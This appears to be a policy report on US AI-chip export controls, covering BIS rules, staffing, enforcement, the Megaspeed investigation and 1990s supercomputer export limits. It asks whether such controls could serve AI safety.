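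Some of the conditions protect American customers. Exports to China may not delay their orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. For each product, the total computing power an exporter sells to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China, with about six times the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. If American sales doubled, the Chinese limit would double too. That makes sense for a government trying to stay ahead, but a limit meant to prevent dangerous training runs would not rise because Americans had bought more chips.

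Four other conditions look more like safety standards. One requires the Chinese buyer to check its customers, so that military users and people working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons can't rent the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. These checks could prevent serious harm if they stopped a weapons programme, but they wouldn't prevent an ordinary company from building a dangerous model by accident.

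The condition on physical security is vaguer. In its summary of the rule, BIS says the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the clause only requires the exporter to describe them and sets no minimum standard. Officials could still refuse a licence if the description worried them. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate may cover little more than filling in the form, but it doesn't suggest that BIS expected long security reports.

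Every shipment must also go to an independent laboratory, which may test a sample. The laboratory must be based in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. If BIS disqualifies it, the exporters that use it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. Dean Ball proposes similar terms for private AI certifiers, including a similar penalty for the clients of a bad certifier. But the laboratory only checks that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claimed. Because this check must happen in the United States, chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they go to China, which gives the government a chance to tax them. President Trump had said in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the proceeds.

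The last of the four concerns trained models, and applies when the buyer rents out its chips as a cloud service. The exporter must verify that the buyer and its customers will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, or without permission from BIS. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s, because publication gives the weights to everyone. None of the other rules comes as close to controlling the release of models. But it would treat a harmless translation model the same as one that could design a pathogen, and it wouldn't apply to a company that bought H200s only for its own use.

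### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Diffusion rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

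On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the best American chips without restriction, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the licence requirement still applied. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials then argued among themselves about whether they had left a gap by mistake. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) notes that data centres that had received chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice. The dispute was about who owned the buyer, and a subsidiary's safety record did not affect whether it needed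 a licence.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips instead of buying them. BIS had held in 2009, and again in 2014, that access to computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS largely closed this gap when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026.

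Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that later starts serving such companies also needs a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

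Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. These chips would need a little over five years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% of their top 8-bit speed, so the limit is strict by the standards of large training runs. A Chinese company could stay below it by renting from several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to use all the chips for one big model.

BIS wrote the rule to stop foreign actors from using American computing power against US security and foreign policy interests. The dangers it lists include better weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, which safety advocates also worry about. But the rule's duties depend on the customer's nationality. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a thoroughly tested model, and an American company trained an untested one on 100,000 H100s in Texas, only the Malaysian data centre would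 need a licence. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the new rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That reasonably describes what most of these rules are for.

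BIS's press release makes the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president on security and foreign policy. It mentions no role for the government's AI testing agency, even though that agency is in the same department as BIS. Better staff at BIS would make less difference if other parts of the government wrote its most important rules, yet reformers who want a safety-conscious chip regulator usually think about the staff and mission of the agency in charge.

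### Five reversals in eighteen months

Until 2025, the controls mostly became stricter. The law firm King & Spalding lists four rounds of rules between October 2022 and December 2024, each of which added to the controls. The government has since reversed course five times, if a reversal means abandoning, suspending or substantially relaxing an existing control, or giving up an established exemption. The count includes BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), which paused a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. That rule covered many goods besides chips.

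| Date | What changed | Effect | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion rule | Looser | Protests from industry and allies |
| July 2025 | The government let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, three months after restricting them | Looser | Lobbying by Nvidia and trade talks over rare earth magnets |
| November 2025 | BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year | Looser | A trade truce with China |
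| January 2026 | BIS allowed case-by-case sales of H200-class chips to China | Looser | President Trump's decision to permit sales in return for a share of the proceeds |
| November 2026 | BIS brought much remote access under export controls | Tighter | A scandal at Nvidia and pressure from Congress |

The November rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the House had already passed a bill to cover remote access, so the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content.

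Industry, trade talks, money and scandal prompted the five changes, not any discovery about the safety of an AI model. This is discouraging for the durability condition, because a safety rule that depended on the same officials would face the same pressures.

Some chip rules have lasted. Exporters have needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China for more than four years, under presidents of both parties. President Biden's 2023 order on AI developers did not outlast his presidency, and nobody enforced the Diffusion rule's control on model weights. The policy of staying ahead of China has so far survived a change of government much better than duties on American developers. But new presidents often undo their predecessors' work, so these two failures don't prove that safety duties are especially fragile.

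### What China has demanded

China's demands about chips also have little to do with testing models. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it down remotely. The regulator cited proposals by American lawmakers to put location tracking in exported chips, and Nvidia denied that the H20 had any such functions. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop buying Nvidia's RTX 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. The government wanted protection from American surveillance and sabotage, and a market for domestic suppliers such as Huawei. This complicates Plan A, which relies on chips that either government can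 locate and halt. China's regulator treated even the possibility of such functions as a threat, though China might more readily accept a treaty that gave both sides the same powers.

### Whether security rules can serve safety anyway

A rule written with China in mind can still make AI safer. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, links the November rule to growing concern about the use of AI to hack and to design biological weapons. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the January conditions are "a substantial fraction of the way" to the chip rules in Plan A, and that hardly anyone noticed when the government introduced them.

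Some of the procedures needed to regulate AI hardware for safety already exist. Exporters tell the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what a chip can do, who will receive it and, for sales to China, which foreign customers will use it remotely. A government that wanted a chip registry could build on those forms. BIS also collects declarations from American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and accompanies international inspectors on their visits. It could draw on that experience if the United States and China ever agreed to inspect each other's data centres.

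But these records cover only chips that leave the United States, and the largest developers do much of their training inside the country. BIS can't create a registry of domestic chips by expanding its export forms. It would need authority from Congress, which would have to decide that American companies are also a source of danger. Officials have treated the danger as foreign for four years, so they may find that decision harder than designing the registry.

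The other possible benefit is a slower spread of chips. If fewer countries can train the most advanced models, governments have fewer developers to watch and fewer parties to bring into an agreement. Export controls might also give American companies time to be careful. Suppose they are nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and the controls extend that to fifteen. They could then spend six extra months on testing and still be nine months ahead.

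That argument makes export controls potentially quite valuable for safety, but only if someone decides to use the extra time for testing, which none of the chip rules requires. The companies are also racing each other, so a longer lead over China gives OpenAI no more room for caution against Anthropic. A domestic testing requirement could make companies use the lead to improve safety, and export controls would make that requirement easier to defend against the objection that China will catch up.

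A rule's purpose also affects what a government will accept in exchange for relaxing it. If chip controls are meant to secure economic and strategic advantages, relaxing them for rare earths or a share of Nvidia's revenue can be sensible. The same trade could be disastrous if the controls were what prevented a dangerous training run, and an official who had never thought of them as a safety measure would have no reason to consider that risk.

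## How well the US chip regulator enforces its rules and resists pressure

A government regulating AI chips for safety would have to process licences, inspect data centres and investigate companies suspected of breaking the rules. BIS already does this for export controls, often with the same companies, so its record is some evidence of how competent and independent a safety regulator would be. Auditors have published good data on its competence. There is less evidence about its independence, and much of it comes from one unfinished investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer.

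### Staff and money

The Government Accountability Office's audit *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, an increase of about half after inflation. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 new ones went to an office that protects the US communications supply chain and has little to do with export controls. The division that handles licences grew by only one position, from 217 to 218, while its workload rose over roughly the same period from about 114 applications a year per position to about 174.

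The number of enforcement positions has grown faster, from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024, and growth has sped up since. The older figures below come from GAO, Axios (*BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025) and congressional testimony by BIS's enforcement chief (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). The newer ones come from testimony by the head of BIS (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026) and from Easterling (*BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, 2026).

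| | Earlier | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for all of BIS | About $190 million (2024) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget for enforcement | $87 million (2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Officers stationed abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

Congress may not grant the 2027 request. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million for 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) and received about three quarters of it. The officers abroad also have large areas to cover. In July 2025, dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them, according to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

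Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, that means at least a hundred times its present size, but the request would only slightly more than double it. An agency head asking for money has a reason to exaggerate a shortage, and BIS has not measured this one. GAO found that BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS should write a new plan, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further to the audit's recommendations.

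### Why licences take longer

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and processed nearly 20% fewer applications, according to figures from its annual reports to Congress cited in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). The law gives BIS 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. A July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that BIS has held routine applications indefinitely.

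Exporters describe longer waits than the official average. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and companies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But the official average probably understates the delays, because it can't include applications that are still pending.

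The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has lost experienced staff. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, write that longtime senior officials resigned or came under pressure to go, taking rare expertise with them. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* puts staff turnover at nearly 20%. BIS also divides its attention between export controls and the investigations behind many of President Trump's tariffs.

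According to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, another cause was that Kessler insisted on personally examining nearly every application. BIS processed roughly 30,000 applications in 2025. Someone who spent 250 eight-hour working days doing nothing but reading them would have about four minutes for each.

Kessler says in defence that BIS used to rubber-stamp licences, even for sensitive technologies. If so, some of the delay comes from proper scrutiny, and a safety regulator should sometimes be slow too. But four minutes is not much scrutiny, and when every decision goes through one political appointee, companies know whom to lobby and the system depends on that person's judgement. A safety agency that took two months over each training run because of a queue would annoy careful developers without making them any safer,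 and would give them a good argument for abolishing it.

### Inspections that nobody followed up

After an export leaves the United States, BIS may send an officer to confirm that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined these checks in China and Hong Kong for the five fiscal years to September 2024. There were about 9.3 million exports in that period, and BIS approved 642 checks, or one for every 14,600 exports.

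The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's records. In 23 cases nobody had carried out the check. In most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit but staff had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor, and half of those cases had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to start preliminary investigations in five cases, and in 13 it left Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results off a watch list. Its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Their software sends no reminders, so supervisors have to look up each check by hand.

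BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations but objected to the finding that its enforcement was inadequate. It blamed the previous administration, which was in office for most of the period audited, and argued that inspections are only one part of enforcement. The auditors replied that inspections are the main way BIS confirms that goods have not been diverted. Both points about inspections are fair. The audit also covered goods of every kind, so it can't show how well BIS tracks AI chips.

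A low inspection rate matters less if inspectors choose the right shipments to check. In 2024, BIS checked about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong. If it chose at random, it would have only a 1% chance of checking any of a smuggler's 100 shipments. If its analysts could make each of those shipments 100 times as likely to be checked as the average export, the chance would be about 62%. However, the same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) found flaws in how BIS identified high-risk shipments to Russia and Belarus.

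A regulator of AI data centres would have fewer places to visit than BIS does. If there were 500 large sites, inspecting each four times a year would take 2,000 visits. That is not many more than the 1,509 checks of all kinds that GAO says BIS carried out worldwide in 2023, so the number of inspections should be manageable. The audit gives more reason to worry about follow-up, since in most of the open cases an officer had made the visit but BIS had not acted on the result.

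### How many chips reach China

Peters told a congressional hearing in February 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," the Lokmat Times reported. The amount is very uncertain. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because any such estimate has to rely on reported cases and indirect evidence. Their estimate also covers only 2024, before the largest prosecutions.

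Criminal cases offer a rough check on estimates of chip smuggling. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". At $30,000 a chip, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. That figure rests on allegations and may include chips that never arrived, but it excludes chips moved by smugglers who weren't caught. It suggests that the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range understates the scale of smuggling since then.

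If all 140,000 chips were H100s and one company could use them together, it could reach President Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Anthropic was using more than eight times that much computing power by the end of 2025, so the controls may still hold Chinese developers back a good deal. A leak of this size is a partial failure for a rule meant to slow a rival. It would be more serious for a cap meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because one large hidden cluster could be enough to defeat the cap.

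### Fines and prosecutions

The main criminal cases of 2025 and 2026 vary greatly in size. In Texas, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025, alleging that about 400 older A100 chips had reached China. The largest case is the indictment of three people over what Kessler calls a "multi-billion dollar scheme" to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

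BIS can also impose civil penalties itself. According to Kessler, these rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 administrative penalties were already double the previous year's. However, the totals depend on very few cases. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of the 2026 financial year. One settlement, with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, accounted for $252 million of that, or almost 98%. A record total can therefore be weak evidence of how often BIS catches violators.

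The Applied Materials case is better evidence of independence. Applied Materials is a large American company, and Peters says it paid the maximum legal penalty for exporting equipment to a blacklisted company. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, paid BIS $95 million. A regulator that always protected its country's technology industry would not have imposed these penalties, though neither case concerned the sale of AI chips.

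Peters thinks the maximum fine is too low. It is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. If a seller cares only about money and makes a 40% profit on an illegal sale, the maximum fine of twice the sale's value would deter them only if the chance of paying it exceeded 20%. The threat of prison deters individuals more strongly, but a company can't go to prison. For a safety rule, a penalty tied to the price of the chips also would not reflect the harm that a model trained on them might do.

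Sheppard Mullin quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Congress that export enforcement agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually". That may help BIS get its budget, but fines would be a poor measure of a safety regulator, which would collect none if every company obeyed the rules.

### Megaspeed, from inspection to criminal inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres with Nvidia chips. According to the joint statement of 17 November 2026, the main official document about the case, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export violations. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents inspected it together with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief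 executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to the statement.

The events of August 2025, which the statement doesn't mention, are known mostly from unnamed officials. According to a New York Times report summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents to say that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler told them to handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought that the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

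*Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Commerce official gave Reuters a similar account of the contact. A BIS spokesperson replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". Nvidia said that, as an American company, it consults department officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance. Megaspeed said it complies with all applicable laws. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that Megaspeed has also hired outside lawyers for an internal review. It adds that Commerce officials deny that any senior official told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

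The departments issued their statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. The statement says only who led the investigation and in what order, so BIS could still have paused its work, although 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, reads it as a denial that the investigation had stalled. The statement neither confirms nor denies that Nvidia contacted the agents.

Nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed or anyone else in the case by 1 December 2026, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), published by Public Trust Tracker, a website that separates allegations from documents. As of mid-November, BIS had also not added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, although listing a company does not require a criminal conviction.

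### Influence or an ordinary handover

These events have two main interpretations. In one, a regulated company used its access to a senior official to take an investigation away from the agents pursuing it. In the other, BIS found signs of a crime and referred the case to the department that prosecutes crimes, as it should.

Several facts fit the ordinary explanation. BIS agents can investigate crimes, but only prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The inspection took place before Nvidia's lawyer wrote to the agents. The unnamed officials themselves say that the agents refused the meeting and that Kessler told the agents to follow the rules. Nvidia was also a source of records in the case, so it had legitimate reasons to talk to investigators. Moving the case to another department was probably not a favour to Nvidia, since it exposed one of its customers to criminal prosecutors over whom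 Commerce has no authority.

Teter's use of Kessler's name is a reason for suspicion, because an agent who hears that the boss has approved a contact may feel pressure even if nobody asks for anything improper. The lack of an Entity listing also needs explaining. 吳 relays a Financial Times report that Commerce delayed the listing. Public Trust Tracker records that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "Commerce has the pen" on such listings, and President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Singapore's government, which asked for American help in September 2025, said it had received "limited information or assistance".

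Department insiders make broader accusations. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports former officials' allegations that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a source who says that cases "died inside Commerce", and reports that investigators turned to the FBI. If these accounts are accurate, Megaspeed was part of a pattern. But former staff may have grievances, and prosecutors have charged 17 people, so at least some cases went ahead.

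The long wait for charges is weak evidence of obstruction, because complicated criminal cases with evidence in several countries are often slow. Suppose that 60% of honest investigations of this size, and 90% of obstructed ones, would go this long without charges. Someone who initially thought an honest investigation and an obstructed one equally likely should then raise the chance of obstruction from 50% to 60%.

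The two readings can both be partly true. The unnamed officials' account best supports the version in which the Justice Department asked for the pause because it feared that Nvidia's contact had tainted the case. If so, officials responded properly to a breach of procedure, but a regulated company still changed the course of an investigation, even without winning any concession. That would show that BIS lacked a clear barrier between its agents and a company with an interest in their case, though it wouldn't prove that the agency gave in to Nvidia.

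A few documents could largely settle the matter. The most important is the Justice Department's request for a pause, including its date and reasons. If prosecutors had opened their own case in June or July 2025, before Nvidia's emails, the ordinary explanation would be much stronger. Kessler's messages to Nvidia before August would show whether he gave permission, on what terms, and whether anyone above him had asked him to. Records of the Entity List discussions would show who opposed a listing and why. Investigators could also compare the pace of interviews and records requests before and after August with the pace in similar cases where Nvidia's lawyers did not intervene.

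### What happened once the case became public

The government responded quickly to Congress and the press. On 4 November 2026, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Nvidia's chief executive for a closed briefing. Within two weeks, BIS had published its rule on remote access to chips and the two departments had issued their statement. Dille links the rule to the scandal. On 19 November, House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick for documents by 1 December. He is due to testify on 17 December.

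Commerce's Inspector General has also announced an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026) reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the office to widen the evaluation to the conduct of Lutnick and senior officials. She wants to know whether Lutnick directed Kessler to intervene for Nvidia, and whether Lutnick's connections to the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald influenced the department. Neither has been established. The letter went to a senior Commerce official performing the Inspector General's duties, so the outcome depends largely on whether that official is willing to investigate the head of the department.

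The Inspector General's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), published in March, already included a review of chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so some scrutiny was coming anyway. Routine audits have also made BIS fix specific mistakes. After the auditors found the 13 cases missing from the watch list, BIS added the Chinese parties, opened investigations or did both. But GAO's four recommendations on staffing and information-sharing were all still open after Commerce stopped responding. One of them concerned a problem closely related to independence. BIS had removed conditions from at least five licences without consulting the departments that had recommended them, and Defense Department officials noticed only when they looked up old licences as precedents. BIS said the conditions were redundant or didn't apply.

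So outsiders can correct BIS, at least when a scandal makes ignoring them damaging, but this correction came late. Nvidia's emails became public about 15 months after Teter sent them, when Nvidia's leadership was already under scrutiny for other reasons. That delay may be tolerable for export controls, whose effects build up gradually. But if a large training run takes three months, a developer could complete five in that time.

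Concern among members of both parties about keeping chips from China also helped. Republican committee chairs had a reason to embarrass a Republican administration, and officials in several departments wanted to talk to reporters. A safety regulator that quietly dropped an inquiry into an American company's untested model might not face the same pressure, unless enough politicians saw such a model as a threat in its own right.

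## Earlier controls on computers and encryption

The AI chip controls are only four years old, too new to show whether technical limits stay effective as technology changes. But the US government has set such limits on computing technology before. In the 1990s it required licences to export fast computers, restricted the strength of exported encryption, and designed a chip that would have let officials listen to encrypted phone calls. These measures were meant to serve national security and law enforcement, not to make the technology itself safe. They are still the closest precedents for regulating AI hardware, because officials had to limit what computing technology could do while it was changing quickly.

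### How officials defined a supercomputer

From 1991, the Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the office that later became BIS, explains the calculation. The exporter works out how fast each processor can do arithmetic, adjusts for the length of the numbers the processor handles, and combines the scores of all the processors in the machine. A processor that finishes a 64-bit operation every hundredth of a microsecond scores 100 MTOPS. One that works at the same speed on 32-bit numbers scores about 67. The rating is "theoretical" because it is calculated from the design, not measured in a test. Total processing performance, today's measure for AI chips, works in much the same way.

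Most of the limits below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The figures for 1992 and 1994 are the official definition of a supercomputer. The limits from 1996 onwards applied to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers in those countries faced lower limits until August 2000.

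| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eight years, doubling about every ten months, while chip performance doubled roughly every 18 months. Better chips therefore explain only part of the increase. Manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine, and the government was giving up control over a growing share of the market. According to GAO, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, after the 1996 increase in the limit.

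### How long a limit lasted

In 1999, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that the US government classed as a supercomputer. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* reports that Steve Jobs boasted at the launch that exports to more than 50 countries were banned, and that a television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the computer. Even the entry-level model was over the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. The "ban" was probably part marketing. The G4 seems to have crossed only the lowest limit, 2,000 MTOPS, above which exporters had to notify the government in advance and military buyers needed a licence. The government had already announced that it would raise this limit, but a 1997 law made it wait six months after explaining the change to Congress. By 2004, most new desktop computers scored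 between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, or four to eight times the 1994 threshold for a supercomputer.

A simple formula gives the expected life of a limit when performance doubles every 18 months:

years = 1.5 × log₂(limit ÷ performance of ordinary machines today)

In August 2000, the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, about eight times the score of the fastest mass-market processor, which was about 3,500. If performance doubled every 18 months, computers with one such processor would take about four and a half years to reach the limit. But GAO reports that a computer with four new processors, scoring about 24,000, was due that autumn. At the same rate of doubling, machines of that kind would pass the limit in four months. The government raised the limit to 85,000 in January 2001, a little over four months after announcing the previous one.

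The close match is partly luck, but the formula shows why generous limits don't help much. A limit set at ten times the performance of ordinary machines lasts about five years, and one set at a hundred times lasts about ten.

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into clusters. By 1999, such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, where buyers needed a licence for a single machine of that power. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines and did not stop buyers from combining small ones.

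### The reasons officials gave for each increase

The 1997 law required the president to justify to Congress each increase in the limit. He had to show that other countries could supply computers up to the new limit, list the computers' possible military uses, and assess how those uses would affect American security. GAO repeatedly audited the justifications and found them inadequate.

Officials based the 1996 increase, which came before the law, largely on a Stanford University study's conclusion that computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be impossible to control. GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind this conclusion, and nobody had assessed what China or Russia might do with the machines. The president's report for the August 2000 increase discussed 22 military uses, although a government-commissioned study listed 172 that ran on computers below the new limit. Officials had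 set that limit just above the 26,000 MTOPS of a machine that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001. GAO judged the justification for the January 2001 increase inadequate as well.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS is the clearest example of officials relying on the industry they regulated. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president's report predicted that ten named companies would be selling servers of about that power in early 2002. GAO asked the companies and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Others planned to do so in 2003 or later, or not at all, because they saw little demand. Senior Commerce officials said they lacked the resources to check foreign supply themselves. Computers at or below the new limit could do 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing.

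The audits show that the government had not done the analysis the law required, but they don't show that the increases were mistakes. The State Department accepted that the 2001 report had gaps but argued that clusters had made control impossible anyway. GAO's position was a little awkward, since it had called the controls ineffective in 2000 and then criticised the government for loosening them in 2002. It replied that clusters were a poorer substitute than officials assumed, because they were harder to run than finished supercomputers and a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that they did not offer comparable capabilities.

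Still, officials who base a limit on what industry will sell next have stopped considering what the limit is supposed to prevent. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 figure was based on the market and on what they thought they could control. A safety regulator that relied on chip makers for its forecasts could easily start setting limits the same way, even if no one bribed or threatened it.

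### A new measure in 2006

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS because the measure gave similar scores to clusters of cheap processors and to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more valuable for some military work. MTOPS also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had become good at in order to handle video and sound. This ability could double a computer's score without making it much better at scientific calculation.

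The new measure counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, and multiplied the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", so a vector machine reached it at about 0.8 trillion operations a second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. BIS took account of clusters already running in China when it set the limit.

This was an improvement because it directed the controls at the machines officials most wanted to control, but officials still did not justify the limit adequately. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that they couldn't document how they had arrived at 0.75. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would need no licence under the new limit. That limit also went out of date, and the Bureau of Industry and Security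 raised it again in 2016, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

### Whether the computer controls delayed anyone

The best evidence that the controls worked comes from a 1998 GAO study of where countries such as China could get computers above 2,000 MTOPS. American companies dominated sales abroad, and their few competitors in Japan, Germany and Britain were subject to similar controls. American exporters could not name a sale in the restricted countries that they had lost to a foreign rival. China's best confirmed machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, while Japanese and American companies were competing to sell machines of 20,000 and above. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and observers estimated that the country was three to ten years behind the West.

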